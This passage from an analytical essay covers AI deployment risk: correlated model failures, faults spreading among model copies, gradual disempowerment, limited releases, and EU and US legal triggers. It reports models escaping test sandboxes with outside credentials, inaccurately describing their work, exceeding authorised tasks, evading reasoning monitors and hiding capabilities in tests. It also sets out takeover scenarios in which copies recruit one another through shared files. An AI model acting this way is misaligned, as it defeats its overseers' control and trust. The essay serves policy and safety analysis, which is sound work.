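Shared mistakes also limit how much one model can help check another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, they overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, partly because wrong answers counted as correct when they matched the grader's. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the vote often missed it because models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

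Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked at predictions instead of exam questions. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the chances of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro gives as typical for human forecasters. Part of the correlation arises because he defined error as the predicted chance minus the outcome. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular misconception. Spiro found no clear sign that human forecasters had picked up the models' biases, but his sample was too small to rule it out.

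Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) object more broadly, in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, that two models may fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. Jo and colleagues reanalysed data that Kim and colleagues had used. Once they accounted for question difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less often than expected.

But the adjustment can also hide real monoculture, because researchers infer a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. If all the models have the same blind spot, the questions they miss will look hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with OpenAI's models, which seemed almost unrelated when analysed alone. Their similarity became visible only when the researchers added models from other companies.

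Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a different correction. They compared 38 models on ten sets of questions and corrected for how often the other models chose each wrong answer. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, pairs with the most similar writing patterns scored about 0.17, and pairs with the least similar patterns scored about 0.09. By this measure, shared failure was modest. They did not test whether choosing dissimilar models would make a larger system safer.

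The right measure of shared failures depends on the decision. A hospital that wants a second model to catch the first one's errors needs to know how often both fail on the same case, even if the only reason is that some cases are hard. A regulator deciding whether to encourage more varied models needs to know how many of those shared failures would disappear if hospitals used different ones. Correcting for case difficulty helps the regulator, but it could make the hospital too confident that the second model will catch the first one's errors.

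### Whether copies of one model fail together

Copies of one model are more alike than models from different companies, but sharing weights does not make them all fail at the same moment. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, had small models answer the same sets of questions many times. When each answer used its own random numbers, he found no sign that a mistake on one question made mistakes on others in the same attempt more likely. When all the questions in an attempt shared random numbers or worked examples, the model tended to get groups of questions right or wrong together.

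Copies given the same question can agree on a wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed experiments in which GPT-4.1 answered each difficult science question 50 times. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of its answers agreed, but the shared answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

These results suggest using the formula for independent faults when copies do unrelated work and the shared-trigger calculation when they receive the same input. The experiments measured mistakes on tests, using models older or much smaller than today's best. None shows how often copies would pursue the same unintended goal.

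The distinction also affects whether copies can monitor one another. If misalignment stays bounded, as Barak thinks it mostly is in current models, a copy working on a task and a copy monitoring it are unlikely to collude, so adding monitors can improve the chance of catching a fault. More monitors would not help if the copies shared a hidden goal.

### Faults that spread among copies

A model could have few faults in testing and develop more over months of use. Suppose an unusual task leads one copy in a million to adopt a dangerous goal. The developer might never see this in testing. But if the goal is long-term, that copy has a reason to recruit other copies, since more copies could do more work towards it.

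The copy could spread its behaviour without changing the weights, by leaving instructions in shared code, in memory files or on a website that other copies read. With wider permissions, it might alter the standing instructions that the developer gives to every copy. The behaviour could also spread without a plan, if copies imitated what they found in their surroundings.

Whether such a fault spreads depends on how many other copies each affected copy influences. If the average is one half, one faulty copy leads to only two affected copies, including itself. If the average is two, the fault could reach 30,000 copies after about 15 rounds and 3 million after about 22. Connections between copies therefore matter more than the number of copies, since 100 times as many copies adds only seven rounds. A fault might spread more easily among the copies in case A, which work on the same code, than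 among customers' copies in case B, most of which never see one another's work.

There are a few small precedents. In July 2025, the chatbot Grok repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. Its developer, xAI, said that outdated code had made Grok echo users' posts. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also been exchanging messages, but their tasks were similar, so some might have decided to attack without the messages.

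People can also interrupt the spread by restarting a copy, which removes whatever it picked up from a conversation, although it may pick it up again if the files still contain it. The copy also has to influence others without alerting a monitor. Anthropic's risk report for Claude Mythos argues that the model is not good enough at long, secret plans to spread a fault this way unnoticed. That argument will weaken as models improve. If the fault does spread, the number of harmful acts per copy will rise over time, so a rate measured at release will be too low.

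### Two computer failures

Two disasters that did not involve AI reached large numbers of machines in different ways. One came from a faulty product that was already on millions of computers, while the other came from a harmful program that got in through a much smaller entry point and spread by itself.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers running its software. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The disruption was disproportionately large because those devices included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its loss at $500 million.

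The NotPetya attack began on 27 June 2017. The attackers had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. The American and British governments identified them as Russian military hackers. They used the program's update system to install software that made computers unusable. The software then copied itself to other machines by exploiting a flaw in Windows and stealing passwords. Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in Wired reports that it took down a large Ukrainian bank's network in 45 seconds. Greenberg also reports that it entered the shipping company Maersk's network through a single computer in the Odessa office that had M.E.Doc installed. Maersk later said it had to reinstall 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers.

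| | CrowdStrike, 2024 | NotPetya, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | a mistake in an update | a deliberate attack through an update |
| How it reached so many machines | they already ran the product | it copied itself through connected networks |
| How fast it spread | 78 minutes before the company withdrew the update | seconds to hours within a network |
| Recovery | about 99% of machines were back online after ten days | about ten days for Maersk's main reinstallation, longer elsewhere |
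| Estimated losses | $5.4 billion for the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft | about $10 billion worldwide |

The CrowdStrike loss figure comes from the insurance company Parametrix, and the NotPetya figure comes from a White House assessment. They cover different groups of victims, so NotPetya may not have been exactly twice as costly. Both figures are well above the $1 billion in California's definition of a catastrophic risk.

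The CrowdStrike outage is an example of a shared trigger, and its harm depended on wide adoption. If only CrowdStrike's own staff had used the software, the same mistake would have inconvenienced one company. NotPetya is closer to the danger in case A, because a harmful program with few initial footholds reached companies that had never chosen to use it. But to spread so far, it still relied on many organisations using Windows and having connected their networks. A misaligned system with few users could exploit other people's widely used software in the same way.

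NotPetya took its attackers months to prepare, and an AI system would have to do that work itself. Copying a large model is also harder than copying a small program, because each new machine must be powerful enough to run the model. A misaligned system could avoid this problem by writing a small harmful program and spreading that instead of itself.

### Harm that grows out of dependence

Some harms need wide adoption from the beginning. Paul Christiano's 2019 post "What failure looks like" describes two, and neither requires a single AI system to escape and defeat everyone else.

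In the first, people use AI systems to pursue goals that are easy to measure. Reported crime is easier to measure than actual crime, so if a city asks a system to reduce crime, the system might discourage people from reporting it. People would correct the obvious failures by adding new measures, and the systems would become good at satisfying those too. Eventually, human judgment would have little influence over where society was heading, though there might never be a particular day when people lost control.

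The second involves systems that seek influence, which training might produce by accident. They could behave well for years because that was the best way to gain more responsibility. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might put a few of them in conditions unlike any in their training, and they might fail. Their failures would disrupt other systems, which would fail in turn. This would be a catastrophe only if society relied on automation so heavily that people could not recover without it.

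Robin Hanson objected to Christiano's argument in 2019. Economists have long studied what happens when people hire agents who know more than they do, and Hanson argued that this research gives little reason to expect disaster when the agents become smarter. Employers lose something to self-interested agents but usually still benefit from hiring them. This is good reason to doubt that every imperfect measure leads to catastrophe. But human agents face courts, competitors and the risk of losing their jobs, so the research applies less well to agents that a society depends on too much to dismiss.

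The objection to the second scenario is that it needs many systems to become influence-seeking and then fail in quick succession. The studies of shared errors make simultaneous mistakes plausible but provide no evidence of hidden influence-seeking. Smaller failures would probably also come first and give people a warning. Christiano expected such warnings but feared that people would remove only the visible misbehaviour and leave the systems that hid it better.

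*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose their influence without any sudden advance in AI or any openly hostile system. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over more of these roles, that incentive weakens. A government that gets most of its money from oil can ignore its citizens more easily than one that depends on taxing their wages, and a government funded by automated companies might be in a similar position.

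*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one such path, in which AI displaces workers until many people cannot afford basic necessities. Because no single system causes the harm, much of the remedy the paper proposes concerns how society adopts AI and whether society meets people's needs, rather than the models themselves. A developer could contribute to the harm even if it found nothing wrong with its own model.

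Dependence makes these processes hard to reverse because withdrawing the systems becomes expensive. A simple rule shows how this affects a decision to shut one down:

minimum suspicion = cost of the shutdown ÷ harm it would prevent

Suppose the invented model might cause $10 billion in damage, and a precautionary shutdown would prevent all of it. In case A, the shutdown would cost the developer $20 million in lost research, so it would be worthwhile if the chance that the model was dangerous exceeded 0.2%. In case B, the shutdown would cost the developer and its customers $2 billion, so the chance would have to exceed 20%. Someone who was 5% sure that the model was dangerous should stop it in case A but might reasonably leave it running in case B. If wide use also increased the possible damage, the two thresholds would be closer together.

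The main objection to gradual disempowerment is that people would notice it and react. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two versions of the argument, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, and points out that such accounts assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Mass unemployment might slow that progress by causing strikes, new laws or a fall in demand. Slow adoption by cautious institutions would also give people more time to react. Barak makes a similar point about the fear that AI will create a permanent underclass. He considers this untenable as long as democracy survives, because a government would have to respond if AI caused most voters economic pain.

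This reply depends on voters keeping their power, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt. Elections might continue even as governments come to rely less on voters. The two sides could partly settle the question by watching whether governments still respond to voters as AI takes over more work. But the evidence might arrive only after withdrawal had become very disruptive.

Barak thinks that if advanced AI turns out badly, the most likely reason is a "hot mess" of many problems with no single cause. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, and a serious terrorist attack that uses it leads the American government to restrict the most advanced new models to their developers and national security agencies. China responds with a secret programme, and eventually one side strikes first because it believes it has a temporary advantage. Wide adoption helps to start this chain, but the sudden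 restriction of access makes it more dangerous.

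## Decide who may use the system and what should trigger rules

The developer of the invented model can leave it unused, keep it internal (case A), offer it to chosen organisations, or sell it to the public (case B). Each choice lowers some risks and raises others.

| Choice | Risks it lowers | Risks it raises or leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| No use at all | harm by running copies, misuse by customers, faults that pass to a successor | theft of the weights; a less careful rival may take the lead |
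| Internal deployment only | misuse by customers, copying by rivals, dependence | a few people control the best system, and outsiders can't see what it does |
| Limited release | misuse by the general public; defenders can repair flaws first | the developer chooses who gets the advantage, and few outsiders can look for faults |
| Public release | concentration of power, public ignorance of what AI can do | misuse, dependence, faster research by rivals, many more copies |

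A powerful AI model can endanger the public while its developer merely possesses it or uses it internally. Even an unused model carries some risk, because someone could steal its weights. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares AI with products such as medical devices, which companies test before they sell them. Testing just before release makes sense if most of the danger comes from malicious customers or mass adoption, but it comes too late to prevent harm from possession or internal use.

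### The limited release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic began using the first version of Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026. The public learned about it a month later, when a misconfigured website system accidentally exposed nearly 3,000 company documents. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes the draft announcements among them. Anthropic planned to have a small group of customers evaluate the model's uses in cybersecurity first, then widen access gradually. In the drafts, Anthropic warned that Mythos was far ahead of other models at cyber tasks, and that a coming wave of such models could exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic also wrote that the model was very expensive to run and needed to be more efficient before any general release, so safety was not the only reason for the delay.

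On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards. According to Reuters' *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026), only organisations such as the US government had access to this class of model before then.

Anthropic now releases each new model in two versions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) says the two are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but Mythos is available only through trusted access programmes. The current versions, both numbered 5.2, came out in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that Fable's filters block high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research, and that an older model answers those requests. The public therefore gets most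 of the model's general ability, but only approved organisations can use its riskiest capabilities.

Defenders seem to have used their head start. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that his team had worked with Anthropic all year to find and fix flaws, and that the flaws left after each round were fewer and subtler. He was praising a partner's product, but he described the benefit that a limited release is meant to bring.

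The models' behaviour also improved in Anthropic's tests. The company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But the 5.2 models were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to suspect they were being tested, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic also released several versions during this period, so the figures can't show that holding back the first one made the later ones safer.

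### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a much shorter limited release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got it first, in early September, and that OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT customers "in the coming days". Only a small group of trusted testers kept access to its most powerful cybersecurity functions.

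On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that GPT-6.1 behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests. It sometimes inaccurately described what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

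Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Its system card, a document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safeguards, shows mixed results. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left known obstacles out of its reports. This fault is similar to one that had led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI added monitoring and tightened containment, so GPT-6.2 may be safer in use even if its goals are no better.

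Shelving a release does not by itself stop internal use. According to Rai, Jain said OpenAI keeps a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, which suggests that the bar for its own staff may be lower. But OpenAI also briefly paused training of its most capable systems, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that it resumed only after cutting off their internet access. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had already introduced an alignment evaluation that could block a model from internal use. Such a check could stop the model in case A before any of the 2,000 staff gave it work, provided the model did not recognise the test.

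### The case against delaying release alone

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, argues that holding a model back from the public may do more harm than good if its developer keeps using it. The author calls the conclusion tentative and recommends against delaying public release unless the developer also slows development and internal deployment.

The argument uses a simplified account of how a takeover might happen:

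1. A developer deploys an AI system internally, and the system does research that leads to a more capable one.
2. The developer releases the more capable system to the public. If that system wants to take over and is able to, it does. Otherwise it goes to work inside the company, and the process starts again.

The author thinks it would be too late to put the main safety check at public release, even though the catastrophe in this account happens after that point. By the time of release, the internal system will have shaped its successor's goals. And by the time a successor is capable of takeover, there will be many pressures to release it, including its own efforts. In *AI 2027*, the company and the government defer to Agent-5 by December 2027, years before the AI systems kill nearly everyone.

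Delaying release does not address the main danger, and the author gives reasons to think it adds to that danger. When internal systems are far ahead of public ones, AI is more likely to advance faster than society can understand and respond to it. The gap also leaves the most capable systems to a few people, who could use them to gain power over everyone else. And it keeps better models from outsiders, including researchers who could use them to study AI safety and institutions that could use them to reason and coordinate.

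The gap depends on the pace of progress as well as the length of the delay. About three and a half months passed between the first internal use of Mythos and the release of Fable 5. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. If that is right, the public fell as far behind as it would have in about six and a half months at the old pace. If a developer always waits the same number of months, the gap will widen as its research speeds up.

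Public awareness doesn't depend entirely on release. People learned of Mythos from a leak, when almost nobody outside Anthropic could use it. A developer could also keep a model internal and publish its test results or show it to legislators. The author agrees that access for selected researchers, policymakers and businesses would provide some of the benefits, but thinks most would be lost. People learn what a system can do by using it, and they can ignore a published score more easily than a tool that does part of their job.

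Secrecy may also hide information from people who should have it while failing to hide it from rivals. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, stayed hidden from most of the US Congress but not from the Soviet Union. But a developer that reveals a great deal about its internal systems so that the public can prepare may also show its rivals which research directions work.

Companies may widen the gap between their internal and released systems even if they have no concern for safety. Stix and colleagues argue that a developer whose system can automate research has a commercial reason to keep it from competitors, and that the most advanced systems may never be used outside the companies that built them. If so, rules that make release slower or more expensive would strengthen this incentive.

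### Misuse by customers

The most immediate objection to releasing a powerful model is that some customers would use it to attack people. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that delay probably reduces this danger in the short term, once models are capable enough for catastrophic misuse. It argues that the effect is less clear over roughly one to five years, because gradual release shows people the risks and lets more defenders prepare. In the long term, the worst threats might come from technologies that later AI systems invent, and protection against those would depend on how well society had handled AI in general.

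The balance also depends on the type of attack. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but a model can refuse dangerous biology requests without depriving many defenders of help. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders use the same knowledge, so refusals also hinder the people who repair software. Anthropic's arrangement fits this difference fairly well, since it blocks most biology research for the public but offers Mythos to security teams that apply. Anthropic's experience with Firefox suggests that a limited release can provide much of the defensive benefit.

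Another strategy is to always keep public models well behind the best ones, so that defenders always have the advantage. This might reduce misuse for years, but it would be expensive, and every developer would have to keep to it. If one of them suddenly released its best model, society would face several generations of progress at once without having learned from the intermediate ones.

These judgments depend on how dangerous a particular model is, which developers are not very good at predicting. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. The post argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because a global catastrophe was unlikely at its level of ability.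 A company that can't list the main routes to misuse has a weak basis for such confidence, and a few months of limited release is an easy way to discover some of them.

### Faster research by rivals

Public release also helps other developers, who can use the model in their own research or train their models on its outputs. Both uses would bring more advanced AI sooner and shrink the leading developer's advantage. The author calls this plausibly the biggest downside of release, but guesses that the benefits outweigh it.

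Developers can limit how much rivals gain from their models by blocking some uses. Anthropic has begun trying to stop customers from using its models for frontier AI research, and OpenAI strengthened GPT-6.2's protections against copying. But much AI research is ordinary programming, so a determined rival could still disguise the purpose of its requests.

Whether a smaller lead is bad depends on which danger matters more. A developer that is a year ahead can pause for six months to investigate a suspicious model and stay in front, while one that is a month ahead may feel unable to stop for a week. But a year's lead also gives the developer a year in which nobody else can check its power. Someone who mainly fears misalignment may therefore want the leader to have more time, while someone more worried about a coup by its executives would want it to have less.

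### The higher bar for a takeover from inside

Because a takeover from inside the company requires more capability, delaying release could stop a model that is capable enough to succeed in case B but not in case A. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts this in theory but gives four reasons to expect it to fail in practice:

- The system may appear safe, so nobody sees a reason to hold it back.
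- It may work to bring about its own release, for example by outmanoeuvring people in the political struggle over when it should happen.
- Competition between companies or countries may make such a useful system too tempting to withhold.
- The system may escape, or somebody may steal its weights and release them.

The first two assume a system that is already extremely good at deception or politics, while the others could apply to much weaker systems. All four are reasons to doubt that a developer could withhold a dangerous system forever, but a temporary delay might still be valuable. Suppose that, at the current pace of research, models become capable of takeover from public release a year before they become capable of it from internal use. A developer that withheld its models during that year would have time to look for misalignment. If AI doubled the pace of research, that year would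 shrink to six months. So withholding models would give the developer less time in the situation that worries the author most, unless it also slowed its internal work.

### Limiting internal use first

In a reply to the post, one reader concluded that developers should delay development and internal deployment. The reader guessed that the risk of takeover was much greater from internally deployed models than from public ones, and was puzzled by the post's focus on takeover after release. If the reader is right, the catastrophe could occur in the first step of the post's account, before developers decide whether to release the model. Takeover at that stage requires a more capable system, but the internal copies also start with the widest permissions.

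The author's preferred policy, given in a footnote, is close to this. Companies should release any model that can do all or nearly all AI research to the public before using it for that research, which reverses the usual order. Customers would then have a chance to find faults during ordinary use, before the model helped to train its successor.

Developers can reasonably object that internal use helps them judge whether a model is safe. The author gives this some weight but would rather developers try models in settings with lower stakes than AI research. In the invented company, staff could first use the model for correspondence and accounts. The company could then sell it with filters, and only afterwards let copies edit the training code or administer the clusters. This order helps most with faults that appear in ordinary work. A model that deliberately waited for wide permissions would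 still pass the early stages without showing anything wrong.

Stix and colleagues recommend several checks a developer could apply without releasing anything. The developer would test for scheming before internal use, limit which staff can use the most advanced systems, and have one body approve internal deployment while another monitors it. It would also share information with government agencies and plan for emergencies with them. These measures would reduce some of the danger in case A, but most people would still not know what the system could do.

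The author accepts that delaying release might be a political step towards delaying internal deployment, but says advocates with this aim should acknowledge it. Otherwise a government might delay a release, believe it had dealt with the danger, and leave 30,000 copies running internally.

### User numbers and the EU's "reach"

A law meant to prevent harm from AI needs a trigger, which is a fact about a system or its developer that puts legal duties into effect. Legislators can base the trigger on the number of users, the computing power used in training, the model's capability, or the developer's internal use of the model.

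The European Union's AI Act uses the first three. Companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have extra duties to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The act defines systemic risk partly as a risk "having a significant impact on the Union market due to their reach". Annex XIII lists the criteria the European Commission should consider when deciding whether to designate a model as having systemic risk. The act presumes that a model has a high impact due to its reach once the provider has made it available to "at least 10 000 registered business users established in the Union". The number of registered end-users is a separate criterion.

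Reach is a useful trigger for rules on dependence and correlated failure, since both usually grow as more businesses adopt a model. It could also cover a popular model that was trained cheaply. But the number of businesses doesn't show what they permit the model to do, so the presumption would apply to a model that ten thousand bakeries use to write menus but not to one that a single electricity company lets switch a grid.

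### Training compute

The AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. California's threshold is ten times higher. The invented model's training used 50 times as much compute as the European threshold.

Training compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can calculate it before anybody uses the model. But it is only a rough measure of danger, and it becomes less accurate as training methods improve. If the compute needed to reach the same performance fell by two-thirds each year, developers could build an equally capable model below California's threshold after about 18 months, and below the EU's after about three and a half years. Legislators would have to keep lowering the thresholds, and each reduction would cover more harmless models trained with older methods. A fixed threshold for training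 compute also doesn't account for the ability a model can gain by reasoning for longer.

### Capability

Rules could instead apply when a model is found to have a dangerous capability, as the companies' own policies already do. OpenAI sets "High" and "Critical" levels for several kinds of capability, with stronger safeguards at each. thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released externally at the High level for AI self-improvement. An internal model may have reached that level earlier.

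This trigger is the closest to the danger and could apply equally to cases A and B, but it is hard to measure. OpenAI's own tests found little change in GPT-6.2's biological capabilities, while an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some tests and held back. That is speculation, but a legal duty that starts only when a model reveals an ability would give a misaligned model a reason to hide it. California's act leaves developers to define their own capability thresholds, so two companies could set different thresholds for similar models.

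### Internal use

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, imposes some duties on large AI developers even if they never release a model outside the company. These duties apply to frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including revenue from affiliated companies. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and how they review that risk before using a model extensively inside the company. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

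A developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it makes a new frontier model available to others. *Beware delaying public deployment* lists this among the rules that have delayed or might delay release, but the same act's duties on internal use have the opposite effect. The report should not widen the gap between internal use and release much, because a large developer only has to write up assessments it must make anyway.

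The main duties in New York's RAISE Act do not bind anyone until the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined "deploy" as using a model or making it available to others, with exceptions for developing and evaluating models. The governor negotiated changes before signing the act, and the final version is much closer to California's law. It requires the same kind of transparency report before a model's public release.

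Some other industries already have rules that apply before anything goes on sale. Stix and colleagues looked at biological agents and toxins, new chemicals and new pesticides. Governments commonly require a permit or licence for research, possession or small-scale trials of these, and the applicant has to show that the work will be safe. California's act requires much less, since a developer doesn't need permission to start using a model internally.

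A company whose test agents can damage a stranger's servers has reason to fear legal liability even if it has no customers. The post raises the concern that liability would also favour internal use, because it would delay release without affecting internal deployment. That concern assumes internal deployment doesn't cause direct harm, an assumption the incidents of 2026 weaken.

### What the word "deploy" covers

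In 2025, Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed American and European laws to see whether they could already apply to internal deployment. They found that in most cases "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. Some proposed American laws define a deployer as an organisation that operates an AI system "for internal use" or for others. Colorado's 2024 AI act defines "deploy" as "use". A Texas bill defined it as "put into effect or commercialize", and the word "or" suggests that a company can put a system into effect without selling it. The researchers pointed out that the wording allowed these broad readings, but did not recommend them.

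A broad definition helps only if the duties attached to it address the danger. Colorado's act concerned high-risk systems, and many of the other laws dealt with unfair decisions about individuals. In one of the report's examples, a developer uses an AI system to assign tasks to its engineers, and a proposed Washington state law would have forbidden the system to discriminate among them. That law would have done little about a system that secretly changed the training data for its successor.

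California then chose a narrower definition of "deploy" in the law that matters most for frontier models. The definition excludes internal use, which the act covers separately. This is clearer than relying on a broad reading of "deploy", because a developer can't avoid the duties on internal use by disputing the definition.

It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment. Stix and colleagues conclude that it could, because the act covers "putting into service" as well as "placing on the market", and putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". But Article 2(1) applies "putting into service" to AI *systems*. For general-purpose AI *models*, which carry the duties on systemic risk, it mentions only placing them on the market. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the act, adds that the duties for models should not apply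 to a developer's own model in "purely internal processes", provided that those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that keeps a commercial service running arguably falls outside this exception. That would be harder to argue for a model that only does research, particularly if all its users are in California.

### Which rules would miss case A

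The triggers apply to the same model in very different ways.

| Trigger | Case A: internal only | Case B: internal and public |
|---|---|---|
| EU: 10,000 business users | missed, since it has no business users | met once enough European businesses register |
| EU: 10^25 FLOP | over the figure, but probably outside the duties because the model is not on the market | met if the developer offers the model in the EU |
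| California: report on release | missed | met |
| California: duties on internal use | met if revenue exceeds $500 million | met if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| New York: report on release, from January 2027 | missed | met if revenue exceeds $500 million |
| A capability threshold that covers internal use | met if tests reveal the capability | met if tests reveal the capability |

California's duties on internal use are the only ones in force in the table that would clearly cover case A, but their revenue condition leaves a gap. The duties apply to a new model with no customers if its developer earns billions from older models. But a company funded entirely by investors, selling nothing until it has built something far more capable, could run 30,000 copies without ever reaching $500 million in revenue. It would still have to report certain serious incidents, but not publish a framework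 or send regular summaries of the risk from internal use. Revenue partly measures adoption, so a rule based on it treats a system without customers as less dangerous. A threshold based on spending on computing power would close most of this gap, because nobody can run that many copies cheaply.

Any rule on internal use also faces a timing problem. Anthropic released new versions of Fable in June, September and November 2026, ten to twelve weeks apart. If a developer sends officials a summary every three months, it could arrive after the model it describes has helped build the next one. Requiring developers to notify officials before staff first use a model for AI research would avoid this delay, but the earlier notice would make a difference only if officials had enough expertise and the power to object.
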